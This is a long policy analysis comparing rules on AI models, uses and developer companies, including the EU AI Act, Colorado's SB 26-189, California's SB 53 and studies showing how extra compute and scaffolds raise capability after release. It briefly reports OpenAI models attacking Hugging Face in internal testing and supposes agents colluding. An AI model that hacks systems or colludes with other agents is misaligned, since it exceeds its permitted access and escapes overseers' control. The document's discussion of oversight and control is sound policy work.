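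A model may not have a context, but each system built on it does. Amazon, for example, knew which service Kiro could change and who was using it. McDermid and colleagues suggest that upstream developers describe the general ways a model goes wrong, and that system builders work out what each would mean in their own system. One known weakness is that models may do worse when conditions differ from their training data. The maker of a self-driving car would ask whether different road signs in France and Germany could send the car along an unsafe path. A hospital supplier might ask whether its triage tool had learned from patients with different illnesses.

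This division of work is plausible but largely untested. The York paper calls for research on it and concedes that safety engineers do most of their analysis by hand, which is impossible at the scale and speed of general-purpose AI. It says they will likely need automated tools, perhaps including AI.

Even without a fixed context, it can make more sense to assess an AI system than the bare model. Jackson and colleagues study severe dangers, such as cyberattacks, weapons and some forms of loss of control. They chose to examine AI systems, with their tools, scaffolds and interfaces, because most attempts to model these risks would have to include them.

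### Safety cases

Many industries bring such evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. Developers often start the safety case early in a project, and regulators may use it when deciding whether to approve the system. McDermid and colleagues sketch a version for AI in which one part covers the general-purpose model, another covers any model adapted for a particular purpose, and a third covers the complete system. A hospital supplier could then reuse the developer's argument about the model but would have to provide its own evidence about nurses and patients.

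AI researchers have also proposed safety cases for the most advanced models. McDermid and colleagues discuss one proposal with four kinds of argument: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, controls would stop it, it can be trusted to behave as intended, or a trustworthy AI adviser judges it safe. They doubt that anyone can firmly establish the first without understanding the model's internal workings. They are even more sceptical of relying on an AI adviser, because two models trained on the same data are likely to share weaknesses.

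Safeguards protect less when they share weaknesses. Suppose 20% of attempts to trick a model succeed, a separate filter misses 10% of the resulting answers, and human monitors miss 5% of what gets past the filter. If these failures are independent, 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05, or one attempt in 1,000, gets through all three. But if the filter uses the same model, and every trick that fools the model also fools the filter, one in 100 gets through. Traditional engineers may want fewer than one dangerous failure in a million operations.

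McDermid and colleagues note that developers have reported success rates in the tens of percent for such tricks, which seems very far from that standard. They add that the comparison depends on context. Few nurses will try to trick a triage tool, whereas a criminal can make thousands of attempts on a public chatbot, so a safeguard with the same failure rate may be adequate in a hospital and useless against the criminal.

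Safety cases can also become a formality. Leveson argues that engineers assessing a nearly finished design are under such strong pressure not to find major problems that they try to show it is safe instead of looking for ways it might not be. She cites the inquiry into the 2006 crash of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan, which reached this conclusion about the aircraft's assessment. AI developers face similar pressure when they test an expensive model shortly before release. McDermid and colleagues suggest that a red team present regulators with an opposing "risk case", so that someone has the job of finding what is wrong.

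Open-weight models are the hardest case for the system-safety approach. It depends on controllers that can act and receive feedback, and a developer can do neither once thousands of people have copied its model's weights. Email providers, laboratories and other institutions can still protect themselves, but nobody can write a safety case for every copy. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to draw a system's boundary around the parts its designers can control. The decision to release the weights is the developer's last important action inside that boundary.

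## The case for regulating applications and uses

Laws on applications start with what a system is for, as safety engineers do. A product's intended purpose determines its risk class, which in turn determines what its maker and users must do. The computing power behind the product doesn't affect its class, so a small model that screens job applicants can face stricter rules than a very large one that writes poems.

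### How a purpose leads to duties

The EU AI Act classes a system as high-risk in two ways. AI used as a safety component in certain products, such as lifts, is high-risk if the product already needs an outside safety assessment. Other systems are high-risk because their purpose is on a list of sensitive uses in areas such as education, employment, essential services and border management.

A system's purpose is the one its provider states, in advertising as well as in instructions. A company could not avoid the rules by calling its product "office software" while promising customers that it would rank their job applicants. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, such as putting every CV into the same format, but it never exempts a system that profiles people.

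Most providers of listed systems check their own compliance. Only listed biometric systems may currently need an outside assessor, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus.

When a customer turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one and so becomes its provider, the Omnibus requires the original company to share technical documentation, describe the system's known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. These duties don't apply if the company clearly specified that customers were not to make such a change. The company can therefore avoid them with one sentence in its terms of use. An employer that makes the change anyway then has a provider's duties but little of the information it needs to carry them out.

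### Medical devices and planned changes

The United States has regulated medical devices by intended use since 1976. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts them into three classes, from low-risk products such as tongue depressors to high-risk ones such as pacemakers, and generally demands more evidence for the riskier classes. Software is also a device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, so a language model may be unregulated as a general chatbot but need FDA authorisation when a company sells it to read X-rays. A 2016 law excludes some software that advises clinicians, provided they can review the basis for the advice. Whether a triage tool counts as a device may therefore depend on how it presents its suggestions.

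Software changes much more often than a pacemaker does, and a device manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation from the FDA for any change that could significantly affect safety. In 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they might create. It can then make those changes without a new authorisation.

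Suppose the maker of an X-ray tool plans to retrain it every three months on new images. The plan might allow each new version to go to hospitals at once, but only if it finds at least 95% of fractures in a fixed set of test images. The company would need a new authorisation for the tool to look for tumours as well, because that is a different use.

SB 53, by contrast, requires only a new transparency report when a developer releases a substantially modified model. However, a change plan works only for changes the manufacturer can foresee and control. If the tool runs on another company's model and that company withdraws it, the manufacturer may have to switch to a replacement its plan does not cover.

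### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, but it never took effect. It would have imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers and required annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026, about two months before the law was due to start, as Scace reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026).

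Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the Colorado AI Act on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The date had not changed by 20 November, when Zweifel-Keegan compared the law with new Californian rules in *A view from DC* (2026).

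The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a decision about someone's access to education, work, housing, credit, insurance, health care or essential government services. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. This definition has no threshold for computing power and includes methods much simpler than language models.

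The law exempts medical devices that the FDA oversees. It also exempts most health-care providers, except when they make employment decisions. A Denver hospital is therefore exempt from nearly all the new duties when it uses a triage tool, but not when it uses a tool to screen applicants for nursing jobs.

Colorado's new AI law gives people rights after a bad outcome, but it drops the duties that would have made companies look for discrimination beforehand. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) is therefore only partly right to describe the change as a shift from the technology to its real-world outcomes. Colorado's ordinary laws against discrimination still apply.

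### A hiring tool under three laws

Suppose a large developer trains a frontier model and sells access to it. A small company uses the model to build a tool that scores job applications from 0 to 100, and sells the tool to a retailer that hires in Dublin, Denver and Los Angeles. A recruiter sees the scores and decides whom to interview.

In Dublin, the tool is high-risk because its purpose is to evaluate job candidates. Once the rules apply, the small company will have a provider's duties, which include examining the tool's data for bias. The Omnibus lets the company process sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin, when it cannot detect or correct bias in any other way. The retailer will have a deployer's duties and will also have to tell applicants that it is using the tool.

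The model's developer has its ordinary duties for general-purpose models. It must also agree in writing with the small company on the information, technical access and other help the company needs. Open-source components are exempt from this requirement unless they are general-purpose models, so the developer of an open-weight model could need a written agreement with a company it has never heard of.

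In Denver, the small company must describe the tool's intended uses, its known limitations and, as far as it knows, the kinds of data used in training. It must also tell the retailer about important updates, including changes to the model that are likely to affect the scores. The model's developer shares these duties only if it designed, marketed or contracted the model for use in such tools. If the small company signed up for the developer's standard service without mentioning hiring, the developer would probably have none of these duties.

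The retailer must tell applicants that it uses the tool. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must explain in plain language what part the tool played. The applicant can then correct wrong personal data and ask for a human review, which the retailer must provide if it is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training and the power to change the decision, must look at the original evidence, and may not simply default to the tool's score.

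SB 53 creates no duties for the small company or the retailer. The developer must publish a transparency report and, if it is large enough, a framework. Unfair hiring is not a catastrophic risk, so neither document has to address it.

| | EU AI Act | Colorado SB 26-189 | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | General-purpose model duties; written agreement with the tool's maker | Information duties only if it offers the model for such tools | Transparency report; framework if large |
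| Maker of the hiring tool | Risk management, data checks, records, design for human oversight, proof of compliance before sale | Information on uses, limitations and training data; notice of important updates | None |
| Employer | Human oversight, monitoring, logs, notice to applicants | Notice before use; explanation after rejection; data correction and human review | None |

From 1 January 2027, regulations under California's privacy law will also cover automated decisions about employment. They apply only to businesses above certain sizes, and only when the technology substantially replaces human judgement. Zweifel-Keegan explains that a person counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. If the retailer's recruiter meets all three conditions, California's rules do not apply, but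 Colorado's probably do.

The European and Colorado rules would reveal different problems. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for jobs, and the retailer interviews the 150 men and 100 women with the highest scores. In Colorado, each of the 750 rejected applicants gets an explanation, but none of them can tell from it that men were one and a half times as likely to get an interview. A company could see this by comparing the tool's results for men and women. The EU rules require this kind of check before the tool goes on sale, while Colorado leaves it to companies that worry about discrimination lawsuits.

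### Why regulate the use

The hiring tool shows what model rules miss. It could discriminate just as badly if the small company built it on a model far below the compute threshold, or on a simple statistical formula. The retailer's staff know which jobs are open, who applied and whether recruiters read past the score. A rule on uses assigns duties to the organisation that can see the harm and stop it.

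*Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, a February 2026 essay in IEEE Spectrum, adds that controls on models don't work. According to AI-Radar's summary, it argues that released models can be copied at almost no cost, so licences and limits on open weights burden companies that obey the law while others get around them. It proposes sorting deployments by risk and placing stricter obligations on the riskier ones. General consumer chatbots would face the lightest obligations, such as transparency.

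The point about copying is strongest for models whose weights are already public. A check before release could still be useful, and Anderljung and colleagues used the same fact to argue for such a check.

Others object to holding developers responsible for how other people use their models. Willison (2024) quoted the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who argued that the developer of a model cannot guarantee that it won't be used for harm, just as the maker of a word processor cannot. Howard wanted rules for high-risk uses in areas such as health care and criminal justice. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI start-ups and would benefit from lighter rules on building models, makes a similar comparison with hammers. The law punishes people who attack others with hammers but has no special rules for making them.

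Rules on uses may also last longer than rules on models. An article in Tech Policy Press gives the example of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, which predates the widespread use of algorithms in medicine but still governs how AI tools handle patients' data. Because lawmakers were protecting medical records from anyone who might misuse them, they did not have to predict language models. A compute threshold, by contrast, may need revision every few years.

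### Where rules on uses run out

Many AI products have no single purpose. An employer might use an office agent to book meetings, then ask it to "deal with the job applications". Its maker never sold it for hiring, and may have forbidden that use. Under the EU rules, the employer would probably become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it. Colorado's law excludes general chatbots if nobody markets, configures or intends them for decisions such as hiring and their terms forbid that use. The exclusion would not apply if "intended by a person" includes the employer, but a court would have to settle this.

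A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that regulators cannot foresee every task, tool and context in which a model might operate. It makes this argument about pre-release tests, but the same problem affects a fixed list of high-risk uses. The commentary proposes continuous evaluation in real use, much as governments supervise drivers and doctors. That would help with the office agent, provided someone is monitoring it when it starts reading CVs.

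Rules on uses also work poorly against catastrophic misuse because, as Anderljung and colleagues pointed out, a criminal can use a general-purpose model outside any regulated setting. The hammer comparison works for ordinary crimes such as assault, where the police can arrest the offender afterwards. It is much weaker if a single crime could kill thousands of people, since punishing the offender would do little for the victims. For this reason, governments control the manufacture of some dangerous tools, such as explosives.

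Harm that arises inside a developer's company may involve no customer. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, a rule on sensitive uses would not have applied, because the event involved no patient, pupil or job applicant. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that rules on models and rules on uses may both miss the most distinctive dangers of frontier development, and recommends regulating the large companies that do this work.

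Deployers and small providers can also learn little about a model they reach only through an API, which is the problem Williams and colleagues described. Another article in Tech Policy Press adds that developers charge for this access by the amount of data, which discourages extensive testing. Duties to share information are the obvious remedy, and both the EU and Colorado impose them. But Colorado requires information about training data only "to the extent known", and the maker of the hiring tool may not know what data the frontier model was trained on.

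Another objection is that rules based on use affect more businesses. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* quotes a writer who warns that such rules sound friendly to business but often have a much broader scope. SB 53 covers only the few companies that can train a frontier model. Colorado's law applies to organisations of any size, including non-profits, so a small charity that screens job applicants with AI has to comply. This breadth benefits applicants, because an unfair rejection does them the same harm whether the employer is large or small. But many organisations with no AI experts have to understand the rules, and officials have to supervise them all.

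In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht objects to treating AI as a product. Product rules address one harm at a time, and a company that loses a lawsuit gets no credit for the people its system has helped elsewhere. He considers this a bad fit for a technology whose harms and benefits fall in different parts of the economy. The objection is less convincing for the hiring tool, since its benefits to a hospital would not excuse discrimination by a retailer.

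### Delays in Europe and enforcement in Colorado

The European Union says it postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 because the technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise companies were behind schedule, and because compliance was proving more burdensome than expected. Duties for general-purpose models had already started, but they apply to far fewer companies and do not require each country to supervise schools, banks and employers.

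A grace period could extend the delay. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes that design. The maker of the hiring tool could start selling in November 2027 and avoid the rules for as long as it makes no such change. Replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change, which gives the company a reason to keep an outdated one.

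The Omnibus both delayed and narrowed the rules. It moved machinery to a separate law and specified that AI used only for convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger people or property. Other rules on uses went ahead. Since 2 August, chatbots have had to tell users they are dealing with AI, and deepfakes have needed labels, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These duties are much easier to define than good risk management in a hospital.

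Colorado's first law met political resistance as well as the lawsuit. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the repeal to wider worries about overregulation, including the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws. Enforcement of the replacement may be light. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year and assumed that the attorney general's department would need less than half an extra employee. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed.

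The department has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding and asks for at least another year before the rules apply. An applicant whom a careless employer wrongly rejects may reasonably complain that the department's approach is too lenient, since it gives unintentional violations lower priority.

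### The ban on nudification apps

The EU acted much faster to ban AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban followed an outcry in 2026 over images made by Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). It was in the same amendment that postponed the high-risk duties, and it has applied since 2 December. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

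The ban covers apps that companies sell for this purpose. It also covers a general image generator if people can foreseeably and repeatedly make such images with it, without making significant technical changes to it, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The recitals list possible safeguards both within the model, such as cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, and around it, such as filters and abuse detection. A developer may therefore have to change how it trains a model to comply with a rule about a use.

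The provider's duties matter especially here because the ban on use applies to deployers, and the AI Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for purely personal reasons. A pupil who makes a nude image of a classmate at home would probably not break this part of the Act, though he may well be committing a crime under other laws. The EU put much of the responsibility on the toolmaker, contrary to the hammer argument.

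Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that a model cannot determine whether the person in an image consented. For products intended to make intimate images, the recitals call for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that person's consent. The information then comes from the system around the model, as they would probably have wanted.

NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short a time to judge the ban. But some operators may have no staff or money in Europe, in which case regulators would need help from the companies that host the sites, show them in search results or process their payments.

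## The case for regulating the developer as a company

Rules on uses mostly don't cover what happens inside a developer's company, and rules on models cover only part of it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the company itself. The proposed law would apply to the large businesses that build the most advanced AI, whichever models they train and whatever customers do with them. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that there are five to ten such businesses in the United States. Ball later joined the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy.

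Ball and Ramakrishnan accept much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety depends on the systems and processes around a model. But they expect frontier developers to build and control most of the widely used systems for the foreseeable future, so they would regulate those developers instead of everyone who uses AI. Their expectation fits ChatGPT, which OpenAI runs itself, better than it fits a triage tool from a small supplier.

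Some supporters of regulating the developer cite HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025, as a warning against regulating uses. The bill would have required many companies to write impact assessments for AI that could materially affect someone's access to a job. Read literally, it might have required an assessment from a company that merely advertised a job opening on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

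### Selecting companies by what they spend

In the paper's sample wording, the law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI, or plans to spend that much in the current year. The figure is only an illustration. Lawmakers could instead count spending on computing alone, or combine several tests.

With a spending test, lawmakers would not have to predict how developers will make the next model more capable. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a smaller version called o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o1-mini could outperform many frontier models at coding, although it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A threshold at that level would have missed the model. A spending test would have covered OpenAI regardless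 of its training method, as long as the company spent enough.

Training compute is also getting harder to count. Developers use models to write training data for other models, and a regulator would have to decide whether to count that computation and how to treat a training run that fails halfway and restarts. If two states decided differently, the same model could be a frontier model in one and not in the other. A trigger based on dangerous abilities would avoid this problem, but it would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

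AI research spending also has to be defined. If an engineer divides the week between a search engine and a language model, for example, someone has to decide how much of the salary counts. But these decisions matter mainly for companies close to the threshold, and there are unlikely to be many of them. A developer might also try to split its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that splitting would be obvious among so few firms.

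The table applies California's thresholds and the sample spending test to four imaginary companies.

| Company | Largest training run, in operations | Annual revenue | Annual AI research spending | Under SB 53 | Under the spending test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established leader | 3 × 10^26 | $5 billion | $4 billion | All duties | Covered |
| New start-up | 3 × 10^26 | $50 million | $1.5 billion | Basic duties, no framework | Covered |
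| Company that combines many smaller models | 5 × 10^25 | $5 billion | $2 billion | No duties | Covered |
| Low-cost developer | 1.5 × 10^26 | $100 million | $400 million | Basic duties, no framework | Not covered |

The spending test covers the start-up before it earns much money, but it misses the low-cost developer, whose model could be just as dangerous as the leader's. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this weakness and admit they have no very good answer for developers outside the largest companies. They think rules on the largest companies would still be necessary, but might not be enough, if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons. In their view, strict limits on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation, so they recommend heavy investment in society's defences.

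### Risks that no single model explains

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier developers to banks rather than drug makers. A drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so much of financial regulation applies to the institution. An AI service with hundreds of millions of users is more like the financial product, because attackers keep finding new ways to exploit it and the developer has to keep monitoring it.

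Some dangers inside a developer have little to do with the features of any model. A foreign government might steal a powerful training method and use it to build its own models. An employee might sabotage the company's safety systems, or managers might quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such failures.

Other dangers come from combinations of models. In one of the paper's examples, a developer has a highly capable agent that lacks secret data about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has some. Each might look acceptable on its own but could be dangerous when used with the other. A developer might also run hundreds of small models in parallel, and the low training compute of each would be a poor guide to what they could do as a group.

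Company rules could also avoid the question of when a changed model becomes a new one, which makes SB 53's rule on "substantially modified" models hard to apply. A covered developer could report regularly on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or running. Between reports, it would have to disclose any major decision likely to greatly increase capability or substantially increase the risk of severe harm, whether it described the change as a new model, a new scaffold or a new training method.

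The paper does not settle how strict the duties should be, partly because its two authors may disagree. The lightest version would require only disclosure. A stricter one might make companies write a risk management plan, appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or hire independent auditors for especially risky decisions. The strictest would resemble the rules for nuclear power plants, with operating licences, continuous inspections and security clearances for staff.

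### How far the state laws go

The $500 million revenue test in California, New York and Illinois is already a company trigger, but it applies only to developers that have also crossed the threshold for training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss mixed designs of this kind and think a model trigger with company-wide duties could be a sensible intermediate step.

The state laws impose some of those duties. Large developers must describe their internal governance and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models. California also protects whistleblowers, which Goemans and colleagues count as a measure outside model-level governance.

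But the definition of catastrophic risk ties much of each law back to particular models, because it requires a *frontier* model to contribute to the harm. Suppose a large developer has one model above the compute threshold and hundreds of agents that run on a smaller model below the threshold. If those agents break into a power company together, the law covers the developer but may not cover this risk.

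A different trigger would not solve that problem. If California adopted the $1 billion spending test but kept its definition of catastrophic risk, the law would apply to more companies without covering more of what each one does. A law with a compute trigger could still require a developer to protect its training methods and supervise every agent it runs internally. For risks that come from the surrounding software, a law's duties therefore matter more than its trigger.

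### System, agent and cloud governance

In June 2026 Goemans and colleagues proposed keeping model-level governance and adding to it in four ways, one of which is rules on companies. They expect more of AI's capability gains to come from sources other than better base models, such as better scaffolds.

System governance would put duties on only a few of the companies that build products on someone else's model. A language-learning app usually adds nothing to a model's most dangerous capabilities, so its maker would need no rules beyond existing law. But if such a company builds a coding agent that is significantly more capable than the model inside it, the company could test the agent and add safeguards, as model developers do now. The model's developer could help by explaining the purpose and limits of its own tests. A regulator would still have to find the few relevant companies among a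 very large number.

Agent governance concerns what people delegate to agents and how agents deal with one another. Possible measures include limits on what an agent can access, a unique identifier for each agent and common protocols for how agents communicate. Evaluators would also test agents in groups, since testing one agent cannot show whether two would collude or misunderstand each other.

Cloud governance would rely on the companies that rent out computing power. Someone who gets better results by running a model for a very long time needs a lot of that power, and a cloud company might notice. The company could check customers' identities, scan some activity for signs of misuse, or look for unusual patterns of computation.

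Goemans and colleagues think these methods are most promising in combination. Combining them can reduce false alarms. Suppose a cloud company has a million honest customers and a scanner that wrongly flags one in 1,000 of them. Staff would have to investigate about 1,000 innocent accounts. If they looked only at flagged accounts that also had a sudden spike in computing, and one honest customer in 100 had such a spike for unrelated reasons, about 10 innocent accounts would remain. This calculation assumes that attackers' computing use stands out, which Goemans and colleagues consider uncertain. Privacy law may also forbid some of the monitoring, and customers who rent hardware to run a private copy of a model are particularly hard to monitor.

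The paper acknowledges that company rules also have limits. They work poorly for open-weight models and for development spread across many organisations, where no single company is responsible. Licensing may protect established companies from new competitors. Companies may also comply only in form, for example by holding regular safety committee meetings that change nothing.

Critics could add that so many kinds of rules would spread regulators too thin. Goemans and colleagues answer that governments will be unprepared if they wait until model-level governance has clearly failed. That is a good reason to research and try out these methods now, but a weaker reason to make cloud monitoring compulsory before anyone has shown that it works. Most of the group work at Google DeepMind. Google trains models, builds agents and runs a cloud business, so all four kinds of rules could affect it.

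### The White House commitment

The White House has also chosen to work through companies, but without a law. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page agreement. Duball calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, while Mascellino (2026) calls it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

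The agreement has four layers. A company sets up controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent board committee receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

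These commitments apply to companies, but most of the required checks concern their models. One commitment clearly goes further and commits companies to ensuring that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, which depends on networks and permissions as well as training. The agreement places no duties on schools, hospitals or other deployers. Microsoft and Amazon, which run two of the largest cloud businesses, are not among the six signatories.

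Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies later agreed on. By 31 December each company is to form an internal monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then.

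The auditors have no deadline to finish their work, so a company could meet the December deadline for auditing by signing a contract with an auditor. It does not need to have the standards the auditor will presumably check until a month after that deadline. Illinois's audits will not start until 2028, but the state can require them by law.

### Amodei's legislative outline

Dario Amodei wants Congress to impose legal duties on frontier developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) starts from the idea that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei wants the rules to apply to all frontier AI companies.

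Amodei proposes duties that cover models, training runs and the companies themselves. Compulsory risk assessments and outside testing would presumably deal mostly with models, but evaluators working inside the labs could also observe how the company behaves. The government could block a risky training run before there was a finished model to test.

Amodei's outline also includes a rule on internal use: after building a much stronger model, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Rules that take effect only when a company sells a product could not require this wait. Amodei does not support a general pause in AI development.

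Terry describes the reception outside Anthropic as "chilly". The rules could favour established companies, since a power to block training could work much like a licence, and a large company can afford resident evaluators more easily than a start-up. But the waiting period could hurt the leading companies most, because they are the most likely to have a much stronger model they want to deploy immediately.

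## Whether testing before release captures what is added later

Amodei wants outside experts to test powerful models before release, and developers' own frameworks also rely heavily on such tests. Testing before release works best if a model's risk is largely fixed when training ends, which Goemans and colleagues doubt. They argue that testing can fail because the developer misses some of the model's abilities or can't reduce a danger it has found, or because the harm from missing a danger has grown. They focus on undiscovered abilities, and mainly on "non-model gains", their term for capability improvements that don't come from a better base model.

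### Gains from computing, software and restricted assets

Inference gain comes from letting a model compute for longer on a question or attempt it many times. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model that beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). A criminal who can't get past a closed model's safeguards could therefore download a weaker open model and pay for more computing.

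Systems gain capability from scaffolds, tools, elaborate instructions or fine-tuning for a narrow job. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on a software-repair benchmark with light elicitation and 62.2% with stronger elicitation.

Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer and testers don't have, such as classified data on pathogens or a government's knowledge of undisclosed software flaws. Goemans and colleagues admit that the size of this gain is very hard to estimate, since few people have access to such material. As evidence that it could be large, they say specialised datasets can improve results as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would.

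### Compute-equivalent gain

The thousandfold figure comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They wanted a common unit for comparing improvements, because ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a coding test may represent very different amounts of progress. Their unit, the compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

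1. Train a model with compute C and measure its performance.
2. Add the improvement, such as a web browser, and measure the performance again.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the improvement would need to match the second result.
4. Divide the two: compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

Suppose a model trained with 10^24 operations answers 50% of the questions on a test correctly, or 60% with a calculator. If a model without a calculator would need 5 × 10^24 training operations to reach 60%, the calculator improves the score as much as five times the training compute would, a gain of 5.

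Researchers fine-tuned a small model, Toolformer, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outperformed GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. On these tests, the improvement from tools was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% of the compute of the original training.

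Most of the techniques in the study had gains above 5, and Williams and colleagues used this finding to argue for a safety buffer. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. At the study's estimate of $50 million for the computing that trained GPT-4, those shares are $500,000 and $5,000.

These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. A gain of 20 in arithmetic doesn't make a model as good overall as one with 20 times the training. Their largest figures came from fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text, which gave a gain of more than 67 on mathematics benchmarks. The gain passed 2,000 only when the model also generated many answers and submitted the most common one. These results are weak evidence about what classified data could add.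 Some of the techniques, such as basic tool use, have since become so common that Goemans and colleagues no longer think they change the assessment of a model's safety.

### Measurements from 2026

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, measured inference gain directly in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, allowing many more tokens than usual, replacing old parts of long sessions with summaries, and letting the models submit answers repeatedly. The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest token budget that testers commonly use and the study's higher limit.

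| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget, in tokens | New limit, in tokens | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
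| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains differ so much that no single correction can turn an ordinary test score into an estimate of a model's limit. The usual budgets on the two software benchmarks were already large, so there was less room for further gains. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

The cybersecurity results are more worrying. In a separate set of 71 exercises, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the unusually high limit of 50 million tokens, so the researchers did not find the most those models could do.

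In the main tests, a model got credit if any of its submissions was right. Someone without the answers may not know which submission to trust. On most benchmarks, success rates fell when the researchers counted only the first or last submission. This problem is smaller for hackers, who can usually tell whether a break-in has worked.

Starace measured systems gain by running five models with three scaffolds on the same 139 general-assistant questions, involving tasks such as web research and reading files. One scaffold was a simple loop of reasoning and acting, while the other two made the model plan first. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 points between its best and worst scaffolds, compared with only 6 points for GPT-5.5. Starace had predicted that better models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results did not support this.

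The 28-point figure excludes runs affected by a software fault. Counting those runs as failures reduces the difference to 14 points. The simple scaffold also had somewhat different tools from the others, so the way it organised the work may explain only part of the gap. But an outsider who improves a model can change its tools too, so the comparison still matters for testing before release.

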